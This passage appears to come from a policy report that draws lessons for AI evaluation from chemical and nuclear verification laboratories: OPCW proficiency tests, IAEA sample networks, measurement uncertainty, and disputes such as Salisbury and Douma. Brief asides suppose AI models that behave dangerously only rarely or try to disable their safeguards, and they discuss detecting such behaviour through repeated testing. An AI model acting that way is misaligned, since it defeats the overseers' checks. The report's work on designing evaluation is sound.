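A laboratory that is right 95 per cent of the time has a decent chance of getting onto the list but a poor chance of staying on it. This is a strong argument for repeated testing, which also gives some idea of how good the best laboratories are. By 2020 Livermore had earned an A eleven years in a row, three of them for evaluating other laboratories' reports. If the other eight came from tests like these, a laboratory that is right 95 per cent of the time would have had about a 6 per cent chance of earning all eight, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time would have had a 57 per cent chance. Livermore's true rate is probably closer to 99 per cent than to 95, though a laboratory with such a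 record is also more likely to publicise it.

The assumption of independent errors is clearly wrong, as the ethanimidamides show. A laboratory that lacks the right method for one family of chemicals will miss every chemical in that family but may do well on everything else. Its mistakes come in clusters, so weaker laboratories probably pass somewhat more often than the table suggests, and the very best slightly less often.

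### What a good score leaves unknown

A high score shows that a laboratory can find a chemical and prove it is there, but not that it would report the chemical if its own government wanted it kept quiet. In a test, the laboratory and its government both want the right answer. In a real case involving an ally they may not, and a skilled laboratory is better able than a poor one to invent a convincing excuse. Other safeguards are needed against this, above all having a second laboratory analyze the same sample.

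The scores also come from laboratories that have had time to prepare, since the test isn't double-blind. Livermore knows months ahead that it will be tested in October. Forensic Magazine describes its staff preparing instruments and quality-control samples as the date approaches, then about 20 scientists working long days for two weeks. Laboratories may put the same effort into real cases, given what is at stake, but they wouldn't know the date in advance.

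The scores also don't measure how well laboratories would identify substances that no test has included. The number of chemicals relevant to the treaty is practically unlimited, and three tests had room for only 22. Seven of those places went to thiodiglycol and methylphosphonic acid, a breakdown product of several nerve agents, because the organisers used them repeatedly. Any laboratory that prepares seriously will be ready for those two, but it may do worse on less familiar chemicals. Laboratories that had done well until then got C's when they were tested on the ethanimidamides.

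The organisers can respond by adding new substances. In 2025 the official test for biomedical samples used two Novichok nerve agents and two of their breakdown products, each in a separate sample. The OPCW (2025) gave 22 of the 24 regular participants an A. One laboratory got a B, and a Moroccan police laboratory found none of the four and reported two chemicals that were not there. So most of these laboratories can now identify Novichok agents, at least when they know roughly what to look for.

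AI evaluators would have a worse version of the same problem, because a new model may have an ability that nobody has written a test for, whereas nerve agents do not change between tests.

### A test for ricin, ten years in the making

The OPCW is now trying to extend its tests to biotoxins, poisons made by living things. Its latest trial concerned ricin, which comes from castor beans. Ricin is a large protein, so laboratories need different methods from those they use for nerve agents. Any AI network would also have to start without an established test, and the OPCW's work on biotoxins is a recent example of how an international organisation creates one.

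Progress towards an official test has been slow. Between 2016 and 2024 the OPCW held seven exercises and one trial proficiency test. A second trial, which the OPCW (2026) calls a second step towards an official test, ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Participation was voluntary, and the result did not affect a laboratory's designation. Before the trial began, the participants agreed by consensus on a guideline, three sets of working instructions and the format for reports.

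The OPCW's own laboratory prepared the samples and evaluated the reports, without help from designated laboratories. It followed the quality documents for accredited proficiency tests but did not run the trial under its accreditation. The scoring also differed. There was only one substance to find, so a laboratory's grade depended on how many of the spiked samples it identified the substance in.

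Twenty-three states nominated 31 laboratories for the ricin test. Three withdrew after receiving the samples, and two switched to unrated participation. The other 26 earned 21 A's, 3 B's and 2 D's, and none reported a false positive. A's have been much rarer in the environmental tests, but that doesn't show whether ricin is harder to identify than the chemicals in those tests. Searching for one known toxin is easier than searching for anything that might be relevant, and laboratories that expected to do badly could stay away or withdraw.

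It also makes sense for AI evaluation to start with exercises, then move to trial tests with grades but no penalties, and only then hold official tests. An organiser that skipped the early stages would risk suspending evaluators because of faults in its own test. But after nearly ten years the OPCW still has no official biotoxin test, even though it started with a network of experienced laboratories and an accredited testing programme.

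## How the IAEA checks the laboratories that analyse its safeguards samples

Like the OPCW, the IAEA relies on national laboratories, but it does more of the analysis itself and publishes much less about how well those laboratories perform. The IAEA usually needs a measurement, whereas the OPCW needs to identify a chemical, so the IAEA's checks mostly test how accurately a laboratory measures.

### Who belongs to the network

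The outside laboratories form the Network of Analytical Laboratories, or NWAL. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), it has 26 qualified laboratories, run by the European Commission or located in one of 13 countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IAEA's own two safeguards laboratories are at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories*. The total of 26 evidently excludes them, since Austria is not on the list.

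The United States, Russia and China are all in the network, but it covers far fewer countries than the OPCW's. Iran, for example, has a laboratory in the OPCW's network but none in this one. *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page by the Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina, reports seven American laboratories, six belonging to the Department of Energy and one to the armed forces. They make up more than a quarter of the network. A government that distrusts the United States could reasonably object to that share.

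The laboratories are also close to their own governments. Britain's national nuclear laboratory, for example, has managed the country's contribution since 2008 on behalf of what is now the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to UKNNL's *Recognised on the World Stage* (2026).

### Two kinds of sample

Nuclear material samples are small amounts of material that a state has declared, such as a single pellet of reactor fuel or 5 to 10 grams of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The state reports how much uranium and plutonium each plant holds, and the IAEA uses the samples to check those reports. If a plant holds less than the state claims, some of the material may have gone into a weapon.

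Inspectors take environmental samples to look for nuclear activity that a state has not declared. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, which picks up dust particles too small to see. Work with uranium releases such particles, and each one keeps the mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) that the uranium had when it was released. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb material is enriched to contain far more. The IAEA would therefore need an explanation for a few highly enriched particles in a building said to have handled only natural uranium.

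The IAEA analyses nearly all nuclear material samples at Seibersdorf but can analyse at most 20 per cent of environmental samples there, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*. It therefore depends on outside laboratories mainly for the samples most likely to contradict a government. The same paper estimates that the number of environmental samples rose from about 300 to 600 a year over a decade, while the number of laboratories barely grew. The network then had 25 laboratories in 12 countries and the European Commission, only one laboratory and one country fewer than in 2025.

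The numbers of environmental and nuclear material samples can be about equal. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) gives totals of 481 environmental and 487 nuclear material samples for a year when 183 states had safeguards agreements. In mid-2025, 191 states had them.

### From clean cloth to report

Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* follows a cloth from the IAEA's stores to the agency's conclusions about a state. Inspectors collect a sealed kit of cotton cloths about 10 centimetres across, plastic bags, paper and what Wagman calls pre-inspection check samples. These checks are presumably meant to reveal any dust the inspectors bring in from an earlier site. Contamination is the main worry with this method, because a speck of enriched uranium on the cloth before the inspection would look exactly like evidence against the state.

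The inspector wipes the surface, puts each cloth in its own bag, and seals the bags and paperwork in a larger one. The IAEA has the larger bag carried by hand or sent by secure transport to its laboratories. Staff there screen the cloths for radioactivity to estimate how much material to expect and to keep heavily contaminated cloths away from instruments built to find single particles. They also replace the sample's identifying details with a code. The IAEA then distributes the samples among its own Environmental Sample Laboratory and 16 outside laboratories qualified for this work.

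The code on each cloth sample hides which country it came from, which makes it hard for a laboratory to bias its results for or against that country. The code may protect less well against an expert who recognises the plant a sample came from by its unusual mix of isotopes.

Inspectors normally take several cloths at the same spot, so that more than one laboratory can analyse the dust and some cloths stay in reserve. This resembles the OPCW's split samples, except that a well-mixed liquid divides into nearly identical parts, whereas dust lies unevenly on a surface and two cloths can pick up different specks. Suppose each cloth picks up two highly enriched specks on average, and the specks land independently. About 14 per cent of cloths (e⁻²) will then have none, so two perfect laboratories with one cloth each would disagree about whether such specks were present 23 per cent of the time. A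 disagreement between laboratories therefore does not necessarily mean that either made a mistake.

AI evaluators would face the same difficulty with rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, an evaluator that runs it 200 times has about a 13 per cent chance of never seeing it.

The laboratories measure uranium and plutonium but do not decide whether a state has broken its safeguards commitments. They upload their measurements to a secure database, and IAEA analysts compare them with the state's declaration. A State Evaluation Group of inspectors, analysts and other specialists then considers the results along with everything else the IAEA knows about the state. The group's findings go into an annual report.

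The IAEA reports that its Environmental Sample Laboratory and other members of the network are developing ways to determine the age of uranium particles. This could help to show whether a particle comes from a long-abandoned programme or from recent work.

### Joining the network and staying in it

The IAEA qualifies a laboratory only for particular kinds of work, as accreditation bodies do. Savannah River National Laboratory joined the network in February 2016. By March 2023, according to the laboratory, it had qualified to analyse nuclear material and to provide support such as reference materials and quality control. Its listed qualifications do not include analysing environmental samples.

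In its annual report, the IAEA describes the laboratories as qualified but does not explain how they qualified. The report has no equivalent of the OPCW's table of recent grades.

After a laboratory qualifies, the IAEA monitors it through a quality-control programme with regular interlaboratory comparisons. These comparisons cover the main techniques and are also open to some laboratories outside the network. The IAEA also monitors how samples move through collection, transport and analysis, and includes its findings on measurement quality in yearly internal assessments.

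The most important checks for swipes are blanks and test particles. A blank is a clean cloth, so any uranium on it must have come from the kit, the journey or the laboratory. Test particles are grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across whose composition the organiser knows, and they show whether a laboratory can find and measure particles of that size. They are difficult to make because grains this small must all have the same certified composition. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has organised comparisons using uranium particles of this kind.

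The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* sets out the agency's priorities for raising resources. One is the ability to assure the quality of particle analysis across the network, at Seibersdorf as well as the outside laboratories, including suitable quality-control methods and certified reference materials. The IAEA evidently thinks that checking particle results needs more work, though this doesn't mean that today's results are poor.

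Laboratories that analyse nuclear material can also show their competence in comparisons that the IAEA does not run. One is EQRAIN, organised by CETAMA, a French committee on analytical methods. Research Centre Řež, a Czech institute whose laboratory works for the IAEA under contract, says it came second of 26 laboratories for accuracy in the 2007–2009 exercise. It says it was in the top third of 31 laboratories and methods in 2013–2015, and that it "met the success criteria" in 2017. These descriptions get vaguer with each round, which may mean nothing, and a laboratory that did badly would probably not mention its result. Both are reasons to prefer results published by the organiser.

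### How close is close enough

A plant operator and an inspector who measure the same uranium will get different results. To tell an ordinary difference from a suspicious one, they need to agree on how accurate a competent measurement should be. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) tabulates the uncertainties that a typical plant laboratory, or an inspector in the field, should be able to achieve under normal conditions. The IAEA treats these values as goals and reference points, not as legal requirements.

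When laboratories measure the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in low-enriched uranium with either of two common types of mass spectrometry, the target uncertainty is 0.14 per cent. This is one standard deviation, so about two-thirds of results should be at least that close to the true value. For a sample with 40 atoms of uranium-235 for every 1,000 of uranium-238, that means within about 0.06 atoms of 40. The target for a handheld detector pointed at a steel cylinder of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride is 6.7 per cent, nearly 50 times as large.

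Some of the largest uncertainties arise before the material reaches a laboratory. Fuel pellets are so uniform that it hardly matters which one is sampled. With dirty scrap, sampling alone adds a random uncertainty of about 10 per cent, which no laboratory can remove.

The figure of 0.14 per cent combines a random error and a systematic error of 0.1 per cent each, since √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so it largely cancels out when a laboratory averages many measurements, whereas systematic error, for example from a badly calibrated instrument, is the same each time and remains. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the random error to 0.01 per cent but leaves the systematic error at 0.1 per cent, so the total falls only from 0.14 to 0.10 per cent.

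When experts met in 2010 to revise the values, they argued passionately, according to the IAEA, about whether to keep the two errors separate. Standard guidance for laboratories calls for a single total. The people who evaluate safeguards data insisted on both numbers, because a plant's accounts combine many measurements, and a small systematic error, which goes the same way each time, can add up to a lot of material. The experts kept the two columns and added a third for the total.

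For AI evaluators, poor elicitation is a systematic error, so a report that gave only the random error would look much more precise than it was.

The agreement behind these numbers is as useful as the numbers. For more than 30 years the IAEA has stored its inspectors' measurements alongside the values that states declared for the same material, and its analysts use these pairs to estimate the size of the measurement errors. Specialists from plants, laboratories and national authorities then review the estimates and agree on the targets. China, Russia and the United States were among the countries with a contact person for the latest revision, so experts from rival states helped to decide what counts as a normal difference before any particular case was in dispute.

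A European research association drew up the first list of target values in 1979, and the IAEA published its first international edition in 1993. New editions followed about once a decade, but a conference paper, *International Target Values – Moving Forward with the Continuous Review Process*, describes a network of more than 100 experts who are to review the values continuously.

An AI network would have no such records at the start. It could build them by having developers declare a score for each model and having approved evaluators measure the same thing independently. After enough pairs of scores, it would know how much honest results tend to differ. But AI methods change quickly, so old pairs would soon be of little use for judging results on new models.

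The target value tables cover the weighing, sampling and analysis of nuclear material, but not the analysis of particles collected on cloth swipes. The IAEA's best-documented standard of accuracy therefore applies to nuclear material samples, most of which it analyses itself.

### Turning an error into a score

Organisers of comparisons often convert each result into a z-score:

z = (reported value − reference value) / allowed standard deviation.

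A z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. Beyond 2 in either direction it is questionable, and beyond 3 it is unsatisfactory.

Take the uranium sample with 40 atoms of uranium-235 per 1,000 of uranium-238, and suppose the organiser uses the target value of 0.14 per cent as the allowed standard deviation. That is 0.056 atoms. A laboratory that reports 40.14 gets

z = (40.14 − 40.00) / 0.056 = 2.5,

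which is questionable even though its answer is only about a third of a per cent too high. With a limit twice as generous, it would score 1.25 and pass comfortably. The choice of allowed standard deviation can therefore matter as much as the laboratory's skill, and it is better to make that choice before anyone knows the results.

There are two limits because even a good laboratory sometimes gets a poor score by chance. If a laboratory performs exactly as well as the organiser allows and its errors follow the usual bell curve, about 5 per cent of its scores will fall beyond 2 and about 0.3 per cent beyond 3. If it reports 20 independent results, it has a 61 per cent chance of at least one score beyond 2. Suspending it for one such score would be unreasonable, but asking it to investigate would be sensible. Its chance of at least one score beyond 3 is only about 5 per cent, so a score that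 far out is much stronger evidence of a real fault.

### A different network with public results

The IAEA coordinates another network, Analytical Laboratories for the Measurement of Environmental Radioactivity (ALMERA), whose members are supposed to provide quick and reliable measurements after an accidental or deliberate release of radioactivity. They do not check whether states are hiding nuclear work. Governments nominate the members, and the network is much larger than NWAL. The IAEA's *Analytical Laboratories for the Measurement of Environmental Radioactivity (ALMERA) Network Membership List* (2026) lists 203 members, 201 in 90 countries and two belonging to the IAEA.

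ALMERA publishes its tests in detail. In the 2011 round, described in the IAEA's *ALMERA Proficiency Test*, the organisers sent laboratories three bottles of water with added radioactive substances and a soil sample collected near Chernobyl. Laboratories could report some of their results within three days, as they would have to in an emergency. The report lists the participants with their codes, so readers can look up how each laboratory did.

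Of the 57 laboratories that registered, 51 (89 per cent) reported on time, which the IAEA notes was the highest rate in the network's history. Another 38 members took a worldwide test with the same samples instead, bringing the total to 89. The network had 131 members by the end of 2012, so about a third apparently took neither test. The OPCW's yearly test is much harder for a designated laboratory to skip.

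The IAEA's sea water tests show more clearly how results are distributed. These tests are separate from ALMERA's, and the IAEA organised them with Japan's nuclear regulator because of the Fukushima accident. In late 2016 it sent each laboratory five litres of Mediterranean water with known amounts of tritium, strontium-90, caesium-134 and caesium-137. It published the results in 2019, having published those of a similar 2015 test in 2017.

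| | 2015 test | 2016 test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratories | 43 | 55 |
| Results reported | 131 | 159 |
| Accepted | 69% | 72% |
| Warning | 9% | 11% |
| Not accepted | 21% | 17% |

In these tests, the IAEA used percentage limits rather than z-scores. It rejected caesium results that were off by more than 20 per cent, and tritium or strontium results that were off by more than 25 per cent. Even with these generous limits, it rejected about one result in six in 2016.

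The "warning" category covers results that are close enough to the right value but whose stated uncertainty is unreasonable. Suppose a laboratory reports a figure for caesium-134 that is 10 per cent too high. If it claims an uncertainty of 5 per cent, the IAEA accepts the result, because an error of that size is plausible. If it claims 2 per cent, it gets a warning for being overconfident. It also gets a warning if it claims 25 per cent, because such a vague result is of little use. The same check would be useful for AI evaluators. An organiser that knew the right answer could mark their confidence intervals as well as their scores, so that they would gain nothing by overstating their certainty.

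Caesium-134 also shows how a single technical difficulty can lead many laboratories to make errors, as the ethanimidamides did in the OPCW's tests. It gives off several gamma rays almost at once, and a detector may register two of them as one, so a laboratory that doesn't correct for this will report too little caesium-134. The IAEA accepted 60 per cent of the caesium-134 results in 2015 and 80 per cent in 2016. Laboratories may have learned from the first test, but the participants were not all the same, and the acceptance rate for caesium-137 fell from 76 to 70 per cent.

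All of this is only indirect evidence about NWAL. Its laboratories were selected, and they measure uranium and plutonium with different instruments and usually to much tighter limits, so they probably do better. The sea-water results are more useful as a warning about the quality of results an AI network might get if it accepted any evaluator whose government wanted it included.

### What differs from the OPCW

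The IAEA's central laboratory at Seibersdorf analyses most of its nuclear material samples, so the agency doesn't need to rely on any government for that work and can compare outside laboratories' results with its own. The OPCW's arrangement lacks this advantage. But a state that disputes a result from Seibersdorf is disputing the work of the organisation investigating that state. In off-site analysis, the OPCW leaves the findings to laboratories other than its own.

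An OPCW laboratory either proves that a chemical is present or does not, whereas a uranium measurement comes with a range, so two laboratories can report different numbers that are both acceptable. AI capability scores also have a range, so the IAEA's approach is the closer model for judging whether a score crosses a threshold. Checking whether a model ever tries to disable its safeguards is more like searching a cloth for a single speck, and a precise average would not answer that question.

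The IAEA's secrecy is harder to recommend, because a government that doubts one of its laboratories has no grade to look up.

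## What happened when states disputed a laboratory finding

Before 2013, the OPCW had never used its laboratory network for its purpose under the treaty, according to *The centenary of Spiez Laboratory* (Noort, 2025), a speech by the head of the OPCW Laboratory. It has since sent out many authentic samples, and in the best-known cases the accused government or its allies rejected the conclusion. Their specific objections are the best available evidence of what a laboratory network can settle.

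### Salisbury, March 2018

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer convicted in Russia of spying for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Scientists at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. Porton Down belongs to the OPCW's network, but it was working for the British government in this case. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that Russia was very probably responsible, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI recounts. The OPCW's team arrived a week later, so Britain made its accusation before any international laboratory had seen a sample.

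The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes how the team took blood from the Skripals and a poisoned police officer after checking their identities against official documents. The team collected its own environmental samples and kept a full custody record. It also asked for splits of Britain's samples to check the British analysis. Two designated laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the biomedical ones. Britain's ambassador to the OPCW said that all four found the nerve agent (Wilson, 2018, *OPCW Executive Council meeting*).

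The OPCW's public summary confirmed the British identification and described the chemical as very pure, but the OPCW named the chemical only in a classified report that every member state could read. Russia took advantage of this omission. In a statement circulated by the OSCE (2018), a European security forum, its delegation correctly pointed out that the summary mentioned neither Novichok nor Russia.

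### The BZ claim

On 14 April Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had confidential results from Spiez, the Swiss government laboratory. He claimed they showed BZ, a drug developed to incapacitate soldiers, and its precursor. According to DW, he said Spiez had also found A-234, a Novichok agent, but that its presence was strange because it evaporates easily. He added that NATO countries had stocked BZ and that Russia had never developed it (Corder, 2018, *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*). The Trench disputes the claim about Russia, since the Soviet Union had its own variant. Lavrov also asked why the OPCW had left Spiez's conclusions out of its report (TASS, *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*).

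If he was right, the OPCW had suppressed an important laboratory finding. Its Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied four days later in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He said that the OPCW Laboratory had put the precursor, known as 3Q, into the control sample, and that it had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Both laboratories that received the control had reported 3Q, and the OPCW had recorded this in its full report.

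Because the vials look alike, a laboratory has to write up 3Q as carefully as a nerve agent. Russia and the OPCW were probably reading the same line about 3Q in the laboratory's results. Anyone who read it without the key to the codes would see two suspicious chemicals. The key shows that the laboratory passed its check by finding 3Q, which is a reason to believe what it reported about A-234.

Lavrov had claimed that BZ was found as well as its precursor, but Üzümcü said that, apart from the 3Q in the control, the laboratories had identified no chemical other than the nerve agent. Wilson likewise said that none of the four laboratories had detected BZ in any sample collected in Salisbury. In *Statement by Nadine Olivieri Lozano* (2018), Switzerland's deputy representative said that a Spiez report would not have contained the kind of language that Lavrov presented as a quotation. Perhaps Lavrov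 had a garbled or altered summary. Russia's foreign ministry called the OPCW's explanation "disputable" and demanded all the data, according to The Moscow Times (2018).

The OPCW's full report, dated two days before Lavrov spoke, already recorded the 3Q result. But the OPCW Laboratory had prepared the control itself, so a suspicious government still had to take the organisation's word for what the control contained. The OPCW could avoid this by giving several rival states sealed records of each control's contents before sending out the samples. It could also choose a chemical less politically sensitive than the precursor of a weapon associated with one side. An AI network that gave evaluators a model with known abilities alongside the model being tested would need the same precautions.

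### Why the OPCW withholds the laboratories' reports

Üzümcü told the Council that the OPCW withholds the laboratories' full reports from member states to protect the laboratories' identities. The instruments, layout and phrasing in a report could easily reveal which laboratory wrote it. Olivieri Lozano argued that this confidentiality exists to keep the analysis impartial.

The laboratories had reason to fear espionage. According to the news report *Salisbury attack*, alleged Russian spies on their way to Spiez had equipment that could have been used to spy on the laboratory there. The Dutch government later announced that it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers on 13 April, the day before Lavrov's speech, after catching them with hacking equipment near the OPCW's headquarters. According to Corder, Wilson told reporters that Russia was either hacking the laboratories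 or making things up.

Once Lavrov had named Spiez, secrecy mostly made the finding harder to defend. Spiez's contract with the OPCW forbade it to confirm or deny anything. The Trench notes that the Swiss foreign ministry had already all but identified the laboratory in March. According to Swissinfo, the head of Spiez's chemistry department had also told a newspaper that he had "no doubt whatsoever" about the British identification. Even if he was right, the remark was unhelpful because his laboratory might be asked to check the British result. Spiez has earned an A in all but two of its proficiency tests since 1996, according to Noort, but this shows only that it is competent.

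In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Shulgin (2018), Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, argued that no specialist could reach a final conclusion without the chemical and spectral data, which he said the OPCW had given only to London. Üzümcü's account contradicts that last claim, and Wilson said that every delegation had received the same report as Britain. But the demand for data was reasonable, because it asked for the same standard of proof that the OPCW applies in its proficiency tests. Reports with the identifying details removed might have met most of that demand.

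They probably wouldn't have satisfied Russia. In *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative*, Nebenzia (2018), Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, said that Russia would accept no results without full laboratory reports, consular access to Russian citizens and, above all, the direct participation of Russian experts. If an accused state can insist on taking part, it can block a finding by refusing to be satisfied. Russia, Iran and China had already proposed on 4 April that Russia and Britain work together on the case, but the Council did not adopt their draft, according to TASS.

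### From the chemical to the culprit

Nebenzia also asked how one of the blood samples could contain intact nerve agent 18 days after the poisoning, and suggested that somebody had injected the agent shortly before the OPCW's team took the blood. A fifth laboratory could not have refuted this theory, because it would have found the same agent whether or not there had been tampering.

In its papers for the United Nations, Russia argued that other countries could have made the chemical, because an American database had contained its spectrum since 1998. The papers contained no real challenge to the chemical's identity. In November 2019 the OPCW's member states added Novichok agents to the treaty's list of chemicals by consensus, adopting one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia.

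The main dispute was over who had made and used the poison, which the laboratories had not established. Wilson told the Council that neither Porton Down nor the OPCW had identified the country or laboratory of origin. Britain based its accusation on intelligence, Russia's past work with such agents and Russia's motive for killing a defector.

A second poisoning, in nearby Amesbury in June 2018, killed Dawn Sturgess. In its second *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the OPCW identified the same chemical but could not determine whether both poisons came from the same batch, partly because the Salisbury samples had been exposed to moisture and the weather. A British public inquiry later concluded that they most likely did and that the agent was made in Russia (Chemistry World, *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*). It also found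 that President Putin must have ordered the attack on Skripal (Holden, 2025, *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-Russian spy Skripal, UK inquiry says*).

*Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*, by the inquiry's chairman, Hughes (2025), draws on police work, witnesses and secret evidence set out in a closed section. The OPCW had identified the chemical in less than six weeks. The inquiry reached its conclusion about responsibility more than seven years later, based partly on evidence that Russia cannot examine. Russia's current ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, objects to Western accusations on the same grounds, including a newer one that Russia killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with frog poison. He complains of accusations based on "allegedly classified information", according to TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*.

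Russia has also relied on its own OPCW-designated laboratory, citing the military laboratory's analyses in 2024 when it accused Ukraine of using chemical weapons. The Secretariat objected that it had not authorised the work. According to TASS, Russia replied that the laboratory had acted in a national capacity but was still designated. Both statements were correct, and Porton Down had also been a designated laboratory working for its own government in March 2018. But designation doesn't mean that such work is protected by coded samples, controls and a second laboratory. Britain asked the OPCW to check Porton Down's result. Russia requested technical assistance from the OPCW in July 2025 and was still hoping for a positive answer in March 2026.

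### Sarin in Syria

Four laboratories analysed the UN mission's samples from the attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, and Gregg reported that their results were enough for the mission to conclude that sarin had been used. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Security Council that 85 per cent of the blood samples had tested positive.

The two laboratories disagreed about some of the environmental samples from Moadamiyah, one of the suburbs attacked. Neither reported intact sarin there, but they differed over traces of its breakdown products. This isn't surprising five days after an attack, when little is left and one laboratory may detect slightly less than another. Both found intact sarin in samples from the other area, Ghouta's eastern suburbs. Sceptics could cite the disagreement, but it hardly affected the main conclusion, which also rested on blood and urine samples.

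The mission's own report contained a better argument for sceptics. The mission acknowledged that other people had been at the sites before the team, and that some had arrived with suspected munitions during the visit. It took this as a sign that people were moving evidence and possibly manipulating it, which no laboratory can correct for.

Russia built its case on who had used the sarin rather than on denying its presence. Putin wrote in the *New York Times* that September that nobody doubted poison gas had been used, but that there was every reason to blame the opposition. The UN mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks of the attack and gave up a large declared stockpile, but it did so under the threat of American air strikes, so little of the credit belongs to the laboratories.

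In April 2017, there was another sarin attack, on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW's investigators could not safely visit, so they depended on samples that others had collected, and Russia objected to gaps in the chain of custody. But the Syrian government handed over its own samples, and those contained sarin too. Because samples from both sides gave the same result, it was hard to argue that one side had faked them.

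A joint OPCW and UN investigation then compared impurities in the sarin with those in a precursor from Syria's declared stockpile, which the OPCW had sampled before its destruction. It concluded that the sarin was most likely made with precursor from that stockpile. Laboratories could investigate the sarin's origin because they had a sample from the suspected source, whereas the OPCW had no such sample in the Salisbury case. Russia rejected the conclusion, objecting among other things that the investigators had not visited the crater, and in November 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate.

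### Douma

The most damaging dispute came from inside the OPCW. On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus then held by rebels. Witnesses blamed gas from two yellow cylinders found there. Russia said that rescue workers had staged the attack. Shulgin (2018) presented residents of the town to other delegations in The Hague, then called the attack a "blatant provocation" in *Closing Remarks by the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*.

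The OPCW's interim report (2018) said that designated laboratories had found no nerve agent, only various chlorinated organic chemicals. The final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. Russia first responded that it was studying the report and had questions, according to TASS.

Chlorine use is much harder to prove than sarin use. The gas disperses, so laboratories have to look for compounds it leaves behind when it reacts with materials such as wood. Some chlorinated compounds also come from bleach or treated water, so laboratories can identify every compound correctly while scientists still disagree about what released the chlorine.

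Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with the final report, and their documents leaked from 2019 onwards. Ian Henderson, who had studied the damage to the cylinders and the buildings, thought it more probable that somebody had placed both cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, who had worked on the interim report, argued that the chlorinated compounds were present only in tiny amounts and could have had ordinary sources. He also said that toxicologists consulted in June 2018 had found the victims' symptoms inconsistent with chlorine, and that the OPCW had left this out.

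The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and that Whelan had left in August 2018, before the team did most of its work. That work included further laboratory analysis and studies by three outside engineering experts, who thought the damage was consistent with cylinders dropped from the air. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, stood by the report and said that the two men had incomplete information.

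In January 2023, a separate OPCW team with a mandate to identify perpetrators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. The team also examined and rejected the theory that the attack was staged.

The evidence favours the OPCW's conclusion, mainly because the 2023 investigation drew on more material and addressed the alternative explanation directly. But the OPCW never had all the inspectors debate the matter before independent scientists, although its first Director-General, José Bustani, was among those who called for a hearing. One critic left early and so might have missed some of the evidence, but that doesn't answer his argument about trace amounts. An AI network should have a procedure for recording dissent before a dispute arises, since evaluators who agree on a model's answers may well disagree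 about what those answers mean.

### After Assad

For years Russia maintained that Syria had eliminated its chemical weapons. The Russian Mission to the UN said in one speech that only a limited number of Syria's adversaries believed otherwise. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit undeclared sites. In August 2025 a sample from one of these sites tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products, according to the OPCW (2026). Inspectors took four more samples there in January 2026 to send to designated laboratories.

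Russia then questioned the evidence trail. In June 2026 Nebenzia told the Security Council that munitions and chemicals found in Hama and Homs provinces were not conclusive evidence without a guaranteed chain of custody, according to Sputnik Arabic (2026), a Russian state outlet. He argued that the material's origin was hard to establish because armed groups had controlled much of the country. Russia also objected to the OPCW's decision to let Syria destroy such finds quickly, which is a fair complaint if inspectors don't keep enough material for later analysis. By October Syria had destroyed 42 munitions, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

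Syria stopped disputing the programme's existence only after a change of government, and the new government now helps the inspectors.

### Enriched uranium in Iran

In 2003 IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces with cloths at Natanz, where Iran was building an enrichment plant, before any uranium had gone into the centrifuges. Laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium on the cloths. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, although it had previously claimed to have developed its enrichment programme without foreign help.

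Iran delayed allowing swipe samples to be taken at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building first. The samples still contained enriched uranium. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium there. The laboratory finding changed what Iran was prepared to say, though the government was also under heavy diplomatic pressure.

The IAEA could test Iran's explanation that the uranium particles came from imported centrifuge parts. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied the parts, and in 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge components to swipe for dust. If Iran was telling the truth, uranium dust on those components should have the same mix of isotopes as the particles found in Iran. In September 2005 the IAEA's Director General reported that the results tended to support Iran's account of most of the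 highly enriched uranium, but he could not reach a firm conclusion about all the particles, especially the low-enriched ones.

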